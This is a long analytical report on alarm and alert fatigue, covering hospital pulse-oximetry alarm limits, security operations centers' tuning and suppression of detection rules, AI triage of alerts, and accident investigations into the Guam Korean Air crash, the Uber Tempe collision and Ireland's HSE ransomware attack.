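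*Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in the Inpatient Population* (Patient Safety & Quality Healthcare, 2009) describes a team that set a target of one false alarm per patient per shift, because it had learned from earlier trials that nurses begin to ignore a monitor that raises too many. The alarm limit for blood oxygen started at 75% and was raised to 80% after a week of testing. The heart-rate limits were 50 and 140. The bedside alarm waited 15 seconds before sounding, and the system waited another 15 before paging the nurse. If the problem continued for two more minutes, the system paged two other nurses. The ward ended up with about four alarms per patient per day.

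Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports that an oxygen limit of 80% produced 88% fewer alarms than a limit of 88%, and that a 15-second delay removed 71% of the rest. Together, the lower limit and the delay removed about 96.5% of the alarms. With all the readings combined, the ward settings gave 4.2 alarms per 24 hours of monitoring, compared with 83.0 for settings suited to critical care and 320.6 for the most sensitive settings.

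*Impact of pulse oximetry surveillance on rescue events* (Taenzer and colleagues, 2010) compared the 11 months before the change with the 10 months after it. The study counted rescue events, in which a deteriorating patient needed emergency help, and transfers to intensive care. The ranges in the table show the statistical uncertainty.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue events per 1,000 discharges | 3.4 (1.9 to 4.9) | 1.2 (0.5 to 1.9) |
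| Intensive care transfers per 1,000 patient days | 5.6 (3.7 to 7.4) | 2.9 (1.4 to 4.3) |

Two other surgical wards, which did not get the system, showed no change over the same period, which makes it less likely that a general improvement in the hospital explains the result. The result is also better evidence than Boston's 89% drop in alarms, because a hospital could eliminate alarms by turning off its monitors, but that would not reduce the number of patients who need rescuing.

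Transfers to intensive care and emergency rescues both fell. The fall in rescues suggests that staff weren't simply overlooking more deteriorating patients, who would have missed a transfer but tended to need a rescue later. Clinical and technical staff also visited the ward every day for a month to ask nurses about the system, and nurses knew that the hospital was watching the results. This extra attention may have helped as much as the monitors did.

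Dartmouth's ward had no continuous monitoring before the study, so the new monitors added alarms, about four per patient per day, rather than reducing them. The study shows that a quiet monitor can be better than none, but it did not compare quiet settings with sensitive ones. The case for choosing the quiet settings rests on the earlier trials in which nurses stopped listening to alarms.

The benefit also depended on the patients. When Dartmouth extended the system to the rest of the hospital with the same limits for adults, outcomes improved on the surgical wards but not on the medical ones, according to APSF's *Postoperative Monitoring*. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* reports reductions in rescues ranging from 0 to 65%, with the largest on wards where patients took more opioids and already had more emergencies. The threshold rule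 predicts a similar pattern, since a monitor can prevent less harm where the base rate is low.

The same review reports that no patient has died or suffered severe brain damage from opioid-related breathing failure since the system started on the first ward in December 2007. If that period covered 30,000 patients, the true rate of these outcomes could still be 1 in 10,000. We would also need to know how many such deaths occurred before the system started to credit the monitors with the absence of deaths.

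Wide limits can be risky for patients receiving extra oxygen. *Postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression monitoring in the context of supplemental oxygen* explains that their blood oxygen can stay high for some time after breathing starts to fail, so the alarm comes late. In one study it describes, 128 of the 202 patients with complete records had received extra oxygen. For such patients, a limit of 80% with a 30-second delay may leave little time to act, and measuring breathing directly could be safer than changing the oxygen limit.

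Stricter limits would bring back the excess alarms. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*, a 2024 review of the same danger, notes that 37% of patients in one study had blood oxygen of 90% or lower at some point, and many of them were not at immediate risk.

### Whether fewer alarms help patients

Reviews and studies from 2024 to 2026 do not establish that reducing the number of alarms improves patients' health. The studies that cut alarms mostly measured the alarms themselves rather than patients' health. Drew and colleagues cite one calculation in which lengthening the delay before an alarm sounds from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70% of alarms, but it used old recordings and could not show what would have happened to patients. In a Kenyan unit for newborns, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and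 the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but a short alarm isn't necessarily harmless, particularly if it keeps coming back.

Randomised trials of adding monitors to ordinary wards, as Dartmouth did, have had less impressive results. *Pulse oximetry*, a review of the technology, describes a trial with 1,219 surgical patients in which 6.7% of those with continuous monitoring went to intensive care, compared with 8.5% of those monitored only as needed. With so few patients, the true effect could be anything from almost halving the transfers to increasing them by about a sixth.

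*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* combined randomised trials of several systems for detecting when patients deteriorate. Six trials with 13,441 observations reported unplanned transfers to intensive care, and no system had a clear effect on them. The odds of a transfer were 30% lower with continuous monitoring than with standard care, but the interval ran from 63% lower to 28% higher. Three trials of systems that alert staff according to fixed rules reported cardiac arrests. The odds of an arrest were 6% lower with these systems, with an interval from 23% lower to 14% higher. The trials therefore neither confirm nor contradict Dartmouth's result.

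A trial of alarm reduction would need to be far larger. Suppose a hospital with Dartmouth's improved rate of 1.2 rescues per 1,000 discharges wanted to know whether quieter settings had raised it by half, to 1.8. It would need about 65,000 discharges with each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Few hospitals could do that alone, but a group could switch wards to the new settings in a random order and pool their records.

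Quieter wards have other benefits that are easier to establish. Drew and colleagues point out that alarms wake patients and frighten their families, and patients at their hospital persistently complained about noise in surveys. These are good reasons to remove alarms that almost never lead to action, as long as the hospital doesn't present better sleep as proof of safety.

### What people mean by alarm fatigue

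Researchers use "alarm fatigue" to refer to how staff feel, how they behave and what then happens to patients. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German study, describes it as exposure to too many alarms that results in desensitisation, poor alarm management and reduced safety. This definition includes both the cause and the harm, although researchers need to find out whether one leads to the other.

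The study measured fatigue with a 27-item questionnaire and a self-rating scale from 0 to 100%. It found no significant difference in fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but with only 70 nurses it could easily have missed a real difference. Neither measure shows whether a nurse who feels worn out by alarms is slower to reach a patient in danger.

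*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and a lack of evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. Most researchers still accept that more alarms probably mean more fatigue. This is plausible, and part of it is supported by the laboratory studies in which people matched their responses to an alarm's reliability. But those studies concern the share of alarms that are false, and a ward can reduce the number of alarms without changing that share.

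The loose definition matters in practice because nurses can leave an alarm unanswered for several reasons. If they did not hear it, the hospital should make it louder or send it to a pager. If they were with another patient, the ward may need more staff. If they correctly judged that the alarm could wait, nothing went wrong, although the alarm may be unnecessary. There is a strong case that fewer false alarms would improve nurses' responses only when they have stopped paying attention to alarms. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) observed nurses at work because researchers did not know how nurses decide whether to respond on wards where as few as 1% of alarms matter.

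American hospitals must manage alarms even though the evidence is unsettled. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require accredited hospitals to identify their most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether the alarm is needed or just adds to noise and fatigue. Hospitals must also write down the appropriate settings, when staff may disable an alarm, and who may turn one off. According to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), the goals replaced an earlier set without adding new requirements.

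The alarm goal sets no target for the number of alarms, so a hospital can't satisfy it just by switching them off. But it doesn't require hospitals that change their alarm settings to compare patient outcomes before and after the change.

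## Security operations centers: alert logs and interviews about tuning

A security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's computers for attacks, often receives far more alerts than its analysts can read, so it has to keep the number down. Unlike a hospital, which knows when a patient has died, it may never learn of a break-in that raised no alert.

### From detection rule to closed ticket

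An alert usually starts with a detection rule, which describes a sign of attack. The sign might be a string of text in a network message or a machine that contacts hundreds of others within seconds. Software compares the organization's network traffic with the rules and raises an alert when something matches. Teams write some rules themselves and buy others in collections that can contain tens of thousands.

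Another program combines related alerts with other records and presents them to an analyst. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual division of work. Junior analysts check alerts first and pass whatever they can't resolve to more experienced analysts, who work out how far the attack has spread and may block traffic or deactivate an account. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) quotes an analyst whose first-line colleagues cut 300 alerts to five.

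In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. Its analysts group suspicious alerts into an incident, investigate it and label it as anything from a "false positive" to a "successful hack attack". Alerts that aren't grouped into an incident get no label, so the company's records can't show how many of them were real.

Some systems block traffic that matches a rule instead of raising an alert, much as an automated reviewer blocks an agent's action. Three of the nine organizations in *Alert Alchemy* had used such a system, and all three worried most about false positives, because each one could interrupt a client's business. One of them had since switched to alerts. Another changes a rule from blocking to alerting when the rule stops too much legitimate traffic. The rule then still records each match but no longer prevents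 any harm.

### Seven ways to reduce alerts

Teams can make a rule quieter in several ways, and some lose much more than others.

| Change | What the team could lose | Would it notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the rule | Any attack that only this rule would catch | Not from the alerts, because the rule leaves no record |
| Make the rule more specific | New variants of the attack | Only if something else catches them |
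| Raise the threshold | Slow or small attacks that stay below it | Only if someone searches the raw traffic logs |
| Suppress a known source | Attacks by someone who has taken over that machine | Only if the system keeps the suppressed alerts and someone reads them |
| Group similar alerts | Details, such as which machines the attacker reached | Usually, when an investigator needs the details |
| Add context | Attacks that fit an innocent explanation | Possibly, because the alert and the explanation stay on record |
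| Move to periodic review | Time to stop the attack | Yes, if the review takes place |

Adding context is often the best choice when a rule is badly written. A SOC manager interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described a client that apparently sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would contain the same words. A rule that also checked whether the words were part of a product name could remove most of these alarms at little risk.

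Teams have fewer choices with the rules they buy. The supplier's next update overwrites any edits, so teams usually leave a rule alone or switch it off. They also complain about these rules most, so they often switch off the noisiest rules instead of adjusting them.

### Four years of alerts at a research center

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its SOC has nine members and protects a network with more than 17,000 users. The researchers sorted the alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

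| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation. Outside security testers working with the SOC caused 2.7 million of them, mostly by checking for Log4j, a serious software flaw, in early 2022. Turning off the Log4j rules would have silenced most of these alerts but also hidden real attempts to exploit the flaw. Suppressing alerts from the testers' addresses would have removed 19% of all alerts in this period and hidden only attacks from those addresses.

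Grouping also removes information. When the center's software combines many scanning alerts from one source into a single alert, it drops the list of targets. As a result, only 52% of the 14.4 million alerts identified the machine under attack. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing addresses from connection logs, but the center deletes those logs after two years.

During this period, the SOC also had a system that automatically blocked the source of some alerts. The SOC designed it to act only on strong evidence, yet 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. Some of these came from the testers, whose scans deliberately imitate attacks. About 13,800 alerts a day remained for the analysts. At one minute each, reading a day's alerts would take about 230 hours, so nine people could not have read them all.

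As Axelsson's base-rate argument predicts, only 0.01% of the alerts concerned a successful attack. But that share is a poor guide to how useful the alerts were, because it depended mostly on how many alerts a single intruder set off. Only three successful attacks are known from this period. One caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts about successful attacks, and the other two caused 12 and 1. In the largest case, an intruder got in at 3:42 a.m. through a database account with no password, without raising an alert. Two minutes later the compromised machine scanned 250 outside computers and set off the first alert, and an analyst cut it off at 7:11.

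Over the full four years, the SOC recorded 11 successful attacks. It found seven through network alerts and the other four through account owners, mailing lists or other tools. With so few cases, the true share that network alerts miss could be from about 15% to 65%. This count also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered, and some of the "unknown" alerts may have come from such attacks.

Investigating a miss helped the SOC catch a later case. One of the four misses was an intruder who used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency. The SOC wrote a new rule, which later caught an internal user doing the same thing in a case that raised only one alert.

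### Which rules developers change

The company in *Ruling the Rules* had about 130,000 rules, and its logs from 2009 to 2018 contained 62 million alerts. Just 672 rules caused 80% of the alerts, while 85% of the rules never caused any. Analysts opened 150,437 incidents and judged 13,589 of them to be risky, including 106 successful attacks. The paper reports that 16% of incidents were labelled as false positives, but its counts imply about 53%.

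Only 89 of the 672 noisiest rules ever contributed to an incident. The team can't tell from the logs whether the other 583 produced only worthless alerts or whether nobody investigated the right ones, so switching them off would be risky. Keeping only the rules that have already caught something would also be unwise. The 106 successful attacks involved 80 different rules and just 734 alerts, or about 1 in every 85,000, so a rule that has never caught an attack may well catch the next one.

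False positives strongly influenced which of the company's own rules its developers changed. Rules involved in at least one false-positive incident had an average of 1.38 changes to their detection logic, compared with 0.45 for rules whose incidents were all real. Developers also changed rules sooner after false positives, with a median of 13 days, compared with more than 30 days after most other kinds of incident. In a sample of 50 changes, 36% made a rule more specific and 10% made one more general.

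Much of this is sensible, because a rule that raises only real incidents rarely needs repair. But an attack that a rule misses creates no incident for that rule, so nothing similar prompted the developers to widen it. Analysts also sometimes suppressed purchased rules by hand. The data Vermeer and colleagues received didn't show which ones, so they couldn't work out what those rules would have caught.

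NCC Group's *Ruling the rules*, an article on the same research, identifies the company as Fox-IT and calls precision a "go-to" measure because it penalises false positives. The company's own rules had an average precision of 0.74, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for those it bought. However, a rule that raises one correct alert and misses 99 attacks has perfect precision. The in-house rules made up only about 3% of the total but contributed to 27% of the real incidents, which is better evidence of their value.

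*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) also compares useful and noisy rules at a commercial SOC, and notes that developers have no practical guideline for writing good ones. It counts a rule as good if the rule helped detect an incident. This is a reasonable test of existing rules, but it can't identify rules the team needed and didn't have.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. One analyst put false positives at 99% of alarms and added, "we still have to look at them". Most of these were benign triggers. For example, a SOC may get constant warnings that correctly identify outdated Java on systems the organization can't easily upgrade, but nobody intends to act on them. Some interviewees used "false alarm" only when there was no security event at all.

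The difference between a false alarm and a benign trigger matters when a team decides what to silence. A false alarm comes from a faulty rule, and a good repair doesn't lose any real warnings. A benign trigger may point to a real weakness, or to harmless behaviour that looks exactly like an attack, so exempting it can hide an attack too. Someone who breaks in through the outdated Java will be harder to notice if the SOC has silenced warnings about it.

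Fifteen of the 18 analysts and managers whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed said that false positives were not a major problem, possibly because all of them kept correcting false positives by hand. One manager offered to eliminate every false positive but warned, "I am going to miss some of the true positives".

Analysts and managers disagreed more about how to measure a SOC's performance. Half of the analysts who answered considered their SOC's measures inefficient, compared with a tenth of the managers. The study included only 8 analysts and 10 managers, so that gap amounts to a few people. Kokulu and colleagues still make a good case that incident counts and average response times are poor measures of success, because incidents differ so much in severity.

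One manager tried to allow for severity by setting deadlines that ranged from 30 minutes for the most urgent attacks to 48 hours for the least urgent. The SOC met its deadlines 87% of the time, but that figure leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many tickets they close, so an analyst gets the same credit for dismissing a real attack as for dismissing a harmless alert.

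Other pressures encourage more alarms. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts who work for outside clients often report doubtful cases because they fear fines or looking incompetent. Reporting these cases protects the analysts from blame for missing an attack, but the client then has to investigate them, including the false alarms.

### Whether anyone counts the misses

For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or change detection rules, including analysts, incident responders and managers. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised and 16 by its false positives, but only 3 named missed attacks as a main concern. The researchers conclude that there is "barely any feedback loop" for misses. Teams mostly learn about them from attacks on other organizations, through the news or professional contacts.

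One company's developers test each new rule on the networks of several of their biggest clients. If it raises no alerts, they assume it is well written and deploy it. The test shows that the rule won't flood analysts with alerts, but a rule with a typo that keeps it from ever matching anything would also pass.

People in SOCs also seem less sure about misses than about false positives. When Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, 2 disagreed and 4 were neutral. Asked whether their tools often missed attacks, 5 agreed, 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral. The sample is small, but these answers are what one would expect if people rarely find out about misses. The rule developers, meanwhile, believed they were catching all possible threats.

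Too many alerts can cause analysts to miss attacks. One supplier added a rule that flagged any use of an old file-sharing protocol, which many companies still used legitimately. One incident responder said it "broke everything". That many alerts can bring down the SOC's database, leaving analysts unable to see attacks on any client's network. Even a smaller increase can do harm. Analysts at one organization could handle about 300 alerts a day and received almost exactly that many, so extra alerts would have taken time away from the others. Silencing a noisy rule may therefore reduce the total number of missed attacks, but the team can't know that unless it checks what the rule used to catch.

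Several interviewees accepted more false positives from rules that detect severe threats, as the threshold rule recommends. The same incident responder gave 50% as an example of an acceptable share of false positives. That limit is still strict for a SOC with enough analysts, because it implies that a missed attack is no worse than a needless check.

### Ways to make misses visible

Before changing a rule, a team can replay the records of old attacks and see which alerts would remain. In the Illinois database break-in, 1,069 of the 1,101 alerts concerned repeated attempts to log in to web pages. Silencing those would have left 32 alerts, including the first one, so the SOC would still have had a warning. In the cryptocurrency case, however, only one rule fired, so silencing it would have hidden the attack completely.

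Replay works only if the records survive, and the logs Yang and colleagues used were missing the alerts for two of the seven attacks that network alerts had revealed. Replay also covers only attacks that someone discovered, which are few. A changed set of rules that still caught all 11 of the center's known attacks could miss up to about 24% of similar attacks in future.

Simulated attacks can fill some of the gaps. The team copies an attacker's methods on a test machine, without telling the analysts on duty, and records whether an alert appears, whether anyone opens it and what they decide. This tests the analysts as well as the alert rules, much as fictional weapons in airport luggage test the screeners. It won't work if the SOC has suppressed alerts from the testers' addresses, so some tests should come from addresses it hasn't suppressed.

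Someone has to keep a record of these tests. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois logs, active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking.

A team can also sample the alerts it has suppressed, if the system hides them from analysts without deleting them. A disabled rule would have to keep running silently in the background. If analysts open 300 suppressed alerts at random and all are harmless, the share of real ones is probably below 1%. A sample of that size can expose a badly chosen exemption but is too small to reliably find the rarest dangers. About 1 in 13,000 of the Illinois alerts belonged to a successful attack, so a random sample would need about 39,000 alerts to have a 95% chance of including one.

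Sampling machines with unusual combinations of alerts would be more efficient. All three successful attacks from the later period produced such combinations, although three is a small number and the SOC had already found them all.

Every suppression should have an expiry date, a stated reason and a person responsible for it. When the date arrives, that person has to renew the suppression or let the alerts return. Suppressions need this review because networks change and people forget to tell the SOC. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had raised scanning alerts but were not on the SOC's list of approved scanners. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments had set up. Exemptions can also go out of date. If a retired scanner's address passes to a new computer, that computer inherits the exemption.

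The rule developers in *Alert Alchemy* asked for better documentation of rules, such as a history of changes, more often than for any other improvement. An expiry date on each suppression would give them a reason to keep that history current. Expiry dates would also suit the "always allow" permissions that users of coding agents accumulate. The dates should be spread out, because a hundred suppressions expiring on the same morning would cause a flood of alerts.

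The log studies and interviews didn't measure how much any of these practices reduces missed attacks. Teams that adopt them could help measure this by recording how many missed attacks each practice uncovers and how many hours it takes.

### AI triage of alerts

AI triage uses a model to decide which alerts deserve an analyst's attention. Research on it is growing, but *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a review of 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026, finds persistent gaps. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025), a review in *ACM Computing Surveys*, links the strain on SOC staff to the growing number of systems they have to protect.

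Practitioners were slow to adopt earlier tools. Only 2 of the 20 people Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed used machine learning, and interviewees mentioned false positives and the lack of any body to certify the models. In the 2019 interviews, 78% of managers but only 33% of analysts said their SOC had too little automation. One analyst complained that managers didn't realise they were getting lower quality. Current models are far more capable, and OpenAI already uses one to help its security team interpret alerts about Codex. But these models still need reliable examples to learn from and a fair test.

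Analysts' past decisions are a risky source of training examples. In *Ruling the Rules*, analysts investigated only 1.2% of alerts. A model trained to treat the other 98.8% as harmless would learn to dismiss any attacks the analysts had overlooked. If the developers then tested it against the same decisions, repeating those mistakes would raise its score.

Yang and colleagues point out that public test sets usually contain simulated attacks in far higher proportions than a real SOC would see, and don't distinguish successful attacks from failed attempts and benign triggers. They recommend testing with as few as 1 real alert in 10,000.

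Developers should count attacks as well as alerts. A model that forwarded all 1,101 alerts from the Illinois database break-in to analysts but dismissed the 13 from the other two attacks would have caught 98.8% of the real alerts and missed two of the three attacks. Counting an attack as caught when at least one of its alerts reaches an analyst would expose this failure, but it would make attacks that raise many alerts too easy to count as caught. A model that forwarded 1% of alerts at random would have sent analysts about 11 from the database break-in and been credited with catching it. It would almost certainly have missed the cryptocurrency case, which raised only one alert.

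## Accident investigations: warnings silenced, delayed or ignored

Alert logs can show how often people silenced or dismissed warnings, but they seldom show what a particular warning would have prevented. Accident investigators can sometimes work that out, because they spend months or years reconstructing a single event. On Guam, officials had switched off a warning that sounded too often. In Arizona, Uber had programmed a self-driving car to wait a second before braking hard. In Ireland, warnings reached the health service, but nobody acted on them in time.

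### Guam: a temporary change that lasted until the crash

At 1:42 a.m. on August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles from the airport on Guam, a US island in the Pacific, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), describes a warning system that might have saved those who died.

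The system ran on air traffic controllers' radar computers. It compared each aircraft's altitude with a map of the terrain. If an aircraft was too low, or soon would be, a warning appeared on the controller's screen and an alarm sounded. The controller would then warn the pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, installed the system on Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers there considered many of its alerts needless. In March 1993 staff prepared a new version that suppressed every alert within 54 miles, and it went into use in February 1995. The system then covered only a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area and far from the airport.

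According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff on Guam, at the regional office and at the FAA's technical center reportedly agreed to the change only until someone found a better way to deal with the nuisance alerts, but nobody documented the agreement. FAA rules called for a short written report whenever staff inhibited these warnings. The FAA could not explain this particular setting when investigators asked about it.

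The FAA then missed several chances to reverse the inhibition. Inspectors noticed it in July 1995 but recorded it only as information, because the FAA had no policy on the subject, and nobody followed up. A software update in April 1996 kept the same setting. A second inspection in April 1997 didn't mention the inhibition.

The FAA also knew that silencing these alerts could be dangerous. In 1989 an airliner approaching Kansas City hit four power cables in an area where the designers had suppressed alerts to avoid false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and the FAA issued guidance to that effect. In January 1994 the NTSB closed the matter as satisfactorily resolved, and the same month the FAA's technical center delivered the new software to Guam.

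### Sixty-four seconds

On the night of the crash, the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway at the right angle was out of service, so the pilots had to descend in steps, checking their altitude against their distance from a beacon. The captain, who had remarked during the flight that he was sleepy, descended too early. When investigators simulated the flight with the original warning settings, the alarm sounded 64 seconds before impact.

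The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the radar controller to alert the airport tower, the tower to alert the pilots and the pilots to climb. That is plausible, but all three had to act promptly. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, the alarm would have saved the aircraft about half the time. The radar controller had stopped watching the flight while still responsible for it. A separate system put a visual warning on another of the controller's screens six seconds before impact, and the controller apparently didn't notice it in the half-minute it was there. The captain also failed to react to warnings from the aircraft's own equipment.

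The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to check the captain's actions. It also found that the captain's fatigue and the airline's poor training contributed to those failures, and that the FAA contributed to the accident by intentionally inhibiting the warning system. According to the FAA's page about the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, the agency inhibited the system because of "reliability concerns".

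The FAA restored the warnings 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, silencing the warnings for two and a half years would have spared controllers roughly 16,000 nuisance alarms, or about 270 hours of work at a minute each. By the threshold rule, even a small chance of preventing a crash would have justified that work. The original settings must have produced more nuisance alarms, and controllers might have learned to ignore them. But the FAA could have made the same adjustments in 1995 instead of silencing the warnings.

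After the crash, the FAA checked the other sites that used the system. At two of them, staff had set the warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low because the documentation was confusing. Test flights revealed an area in South Carolina where nobody had known the warnings were inhibited.

### Tempe: five seconds of detection and one of waiting

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

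| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified the pedestrian | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, standing still | None |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
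| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alarm sounds, gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | No change | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians.

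Uber had deliberately built in the one-second wait, which it called "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, above 7 metres per second squared (enough to slow the car by nearly 16 mph every second), or a very sudden increase in braking. During that second the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another route, and the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

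Uber told investigators that it had added the wait because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was a reasonable worry. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving. The NTSB report doesn't say that needless braking caused any of those collisions, but they show that a sudden stop in traffic can be dangerous. A needless stop is much more harmful there than it is for a coding agent that has to retry a command.

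The design was weakest in how it used the operator. The wait was partly for the operator's benefit, yet the car gave no alert when the wait began. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to respond. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

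### How much the wait mattered

Removing the wait alone would not have prevented the collision. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The speeds and limits in the report suggest that if the car had braked at once, as hard as the software allowed, it would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph. These estimates are rough and ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

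The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

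Uber had disabled the factory system whenever its own software was driving because the two systems could conflict, not because of false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and there was no rule for which system controlled the brakes if both issued commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out priorities with Volvo.

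The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by the phone. It blamed Uber's weak safety culture for three contributing factors: poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but seldom checked the recordings.

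The NTSB was more measured about action suppression, accepting that a brief wait might be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticized Uber for combining the wait with a design that did not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, and for leaving so little else to protect people if the operator failed.

Uber later shortened the wait in stages, testing the effect each time, and then removed it. It also let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A car rarely needs to brake so hard at that speed, so the result doesn't show what would happen at 45 mph.

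Uber also ran the Tempe scenario through its updated software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The updated software did better because it recognised her sooner, which left time to stop without an emergency.

### Ireland: the warnings arrived

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In May 2021 criminals encrypted much of its data with a program called Conti and demanded a ransom. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which lists what happened before the data was encrypted.

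| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 18 | An HSE computer user opens an infected spreadsheet attached to an email |
| May 7 | The attacker gets into the HSE's servers |
| May 8 to 12 | The attacker gets into seven hospitals |
| May 10 | One hospital finds malicious activity on an important server |
| May 12 | Another hospital tells the HSE's technology office about alerts of malicious activity |
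| May 13 | The HSE's antivirus supplier emails its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with |
| May 13 | The hospital that raised the alarm and the Department of Health stop attacks on their own networks |
| May 14, 1:00 a.m. | The attacker sets off the ransomware |

The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies Beaumont Hospital as the hospital that alerted the HSE on May 12. None of the warnings led the HSE to open a formal investigation. The ransomware affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems, and 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Recovery took over four months, even though the attackers released the decryption key for free after six days.

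Someone noticed the attack and told the HSE at least 25 hours before the damage. On Guam, controllers would have had 64 seconds, and the main problem there, unlike at the HSE, was a silenced alarm. More sensitive alarms would have added little at the HSE unless someone was ready to act on them. PwC found that the HSE had no team able to monitor and investigate alerts effectively, no single person in charge of cybersecurity, and only about 15 people in security roles, who lacked the necessary expertise.

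That is about one person for every 4,700 devices, so too many alerts may have been part of the problem. Telling overload from neglect would require knowing how many other alerts those 15 people received that week and what they did with them. Either way, the HSE had known for years that its security was weak, and had put the chance of a serious cyber incident at 75% in its risk register.

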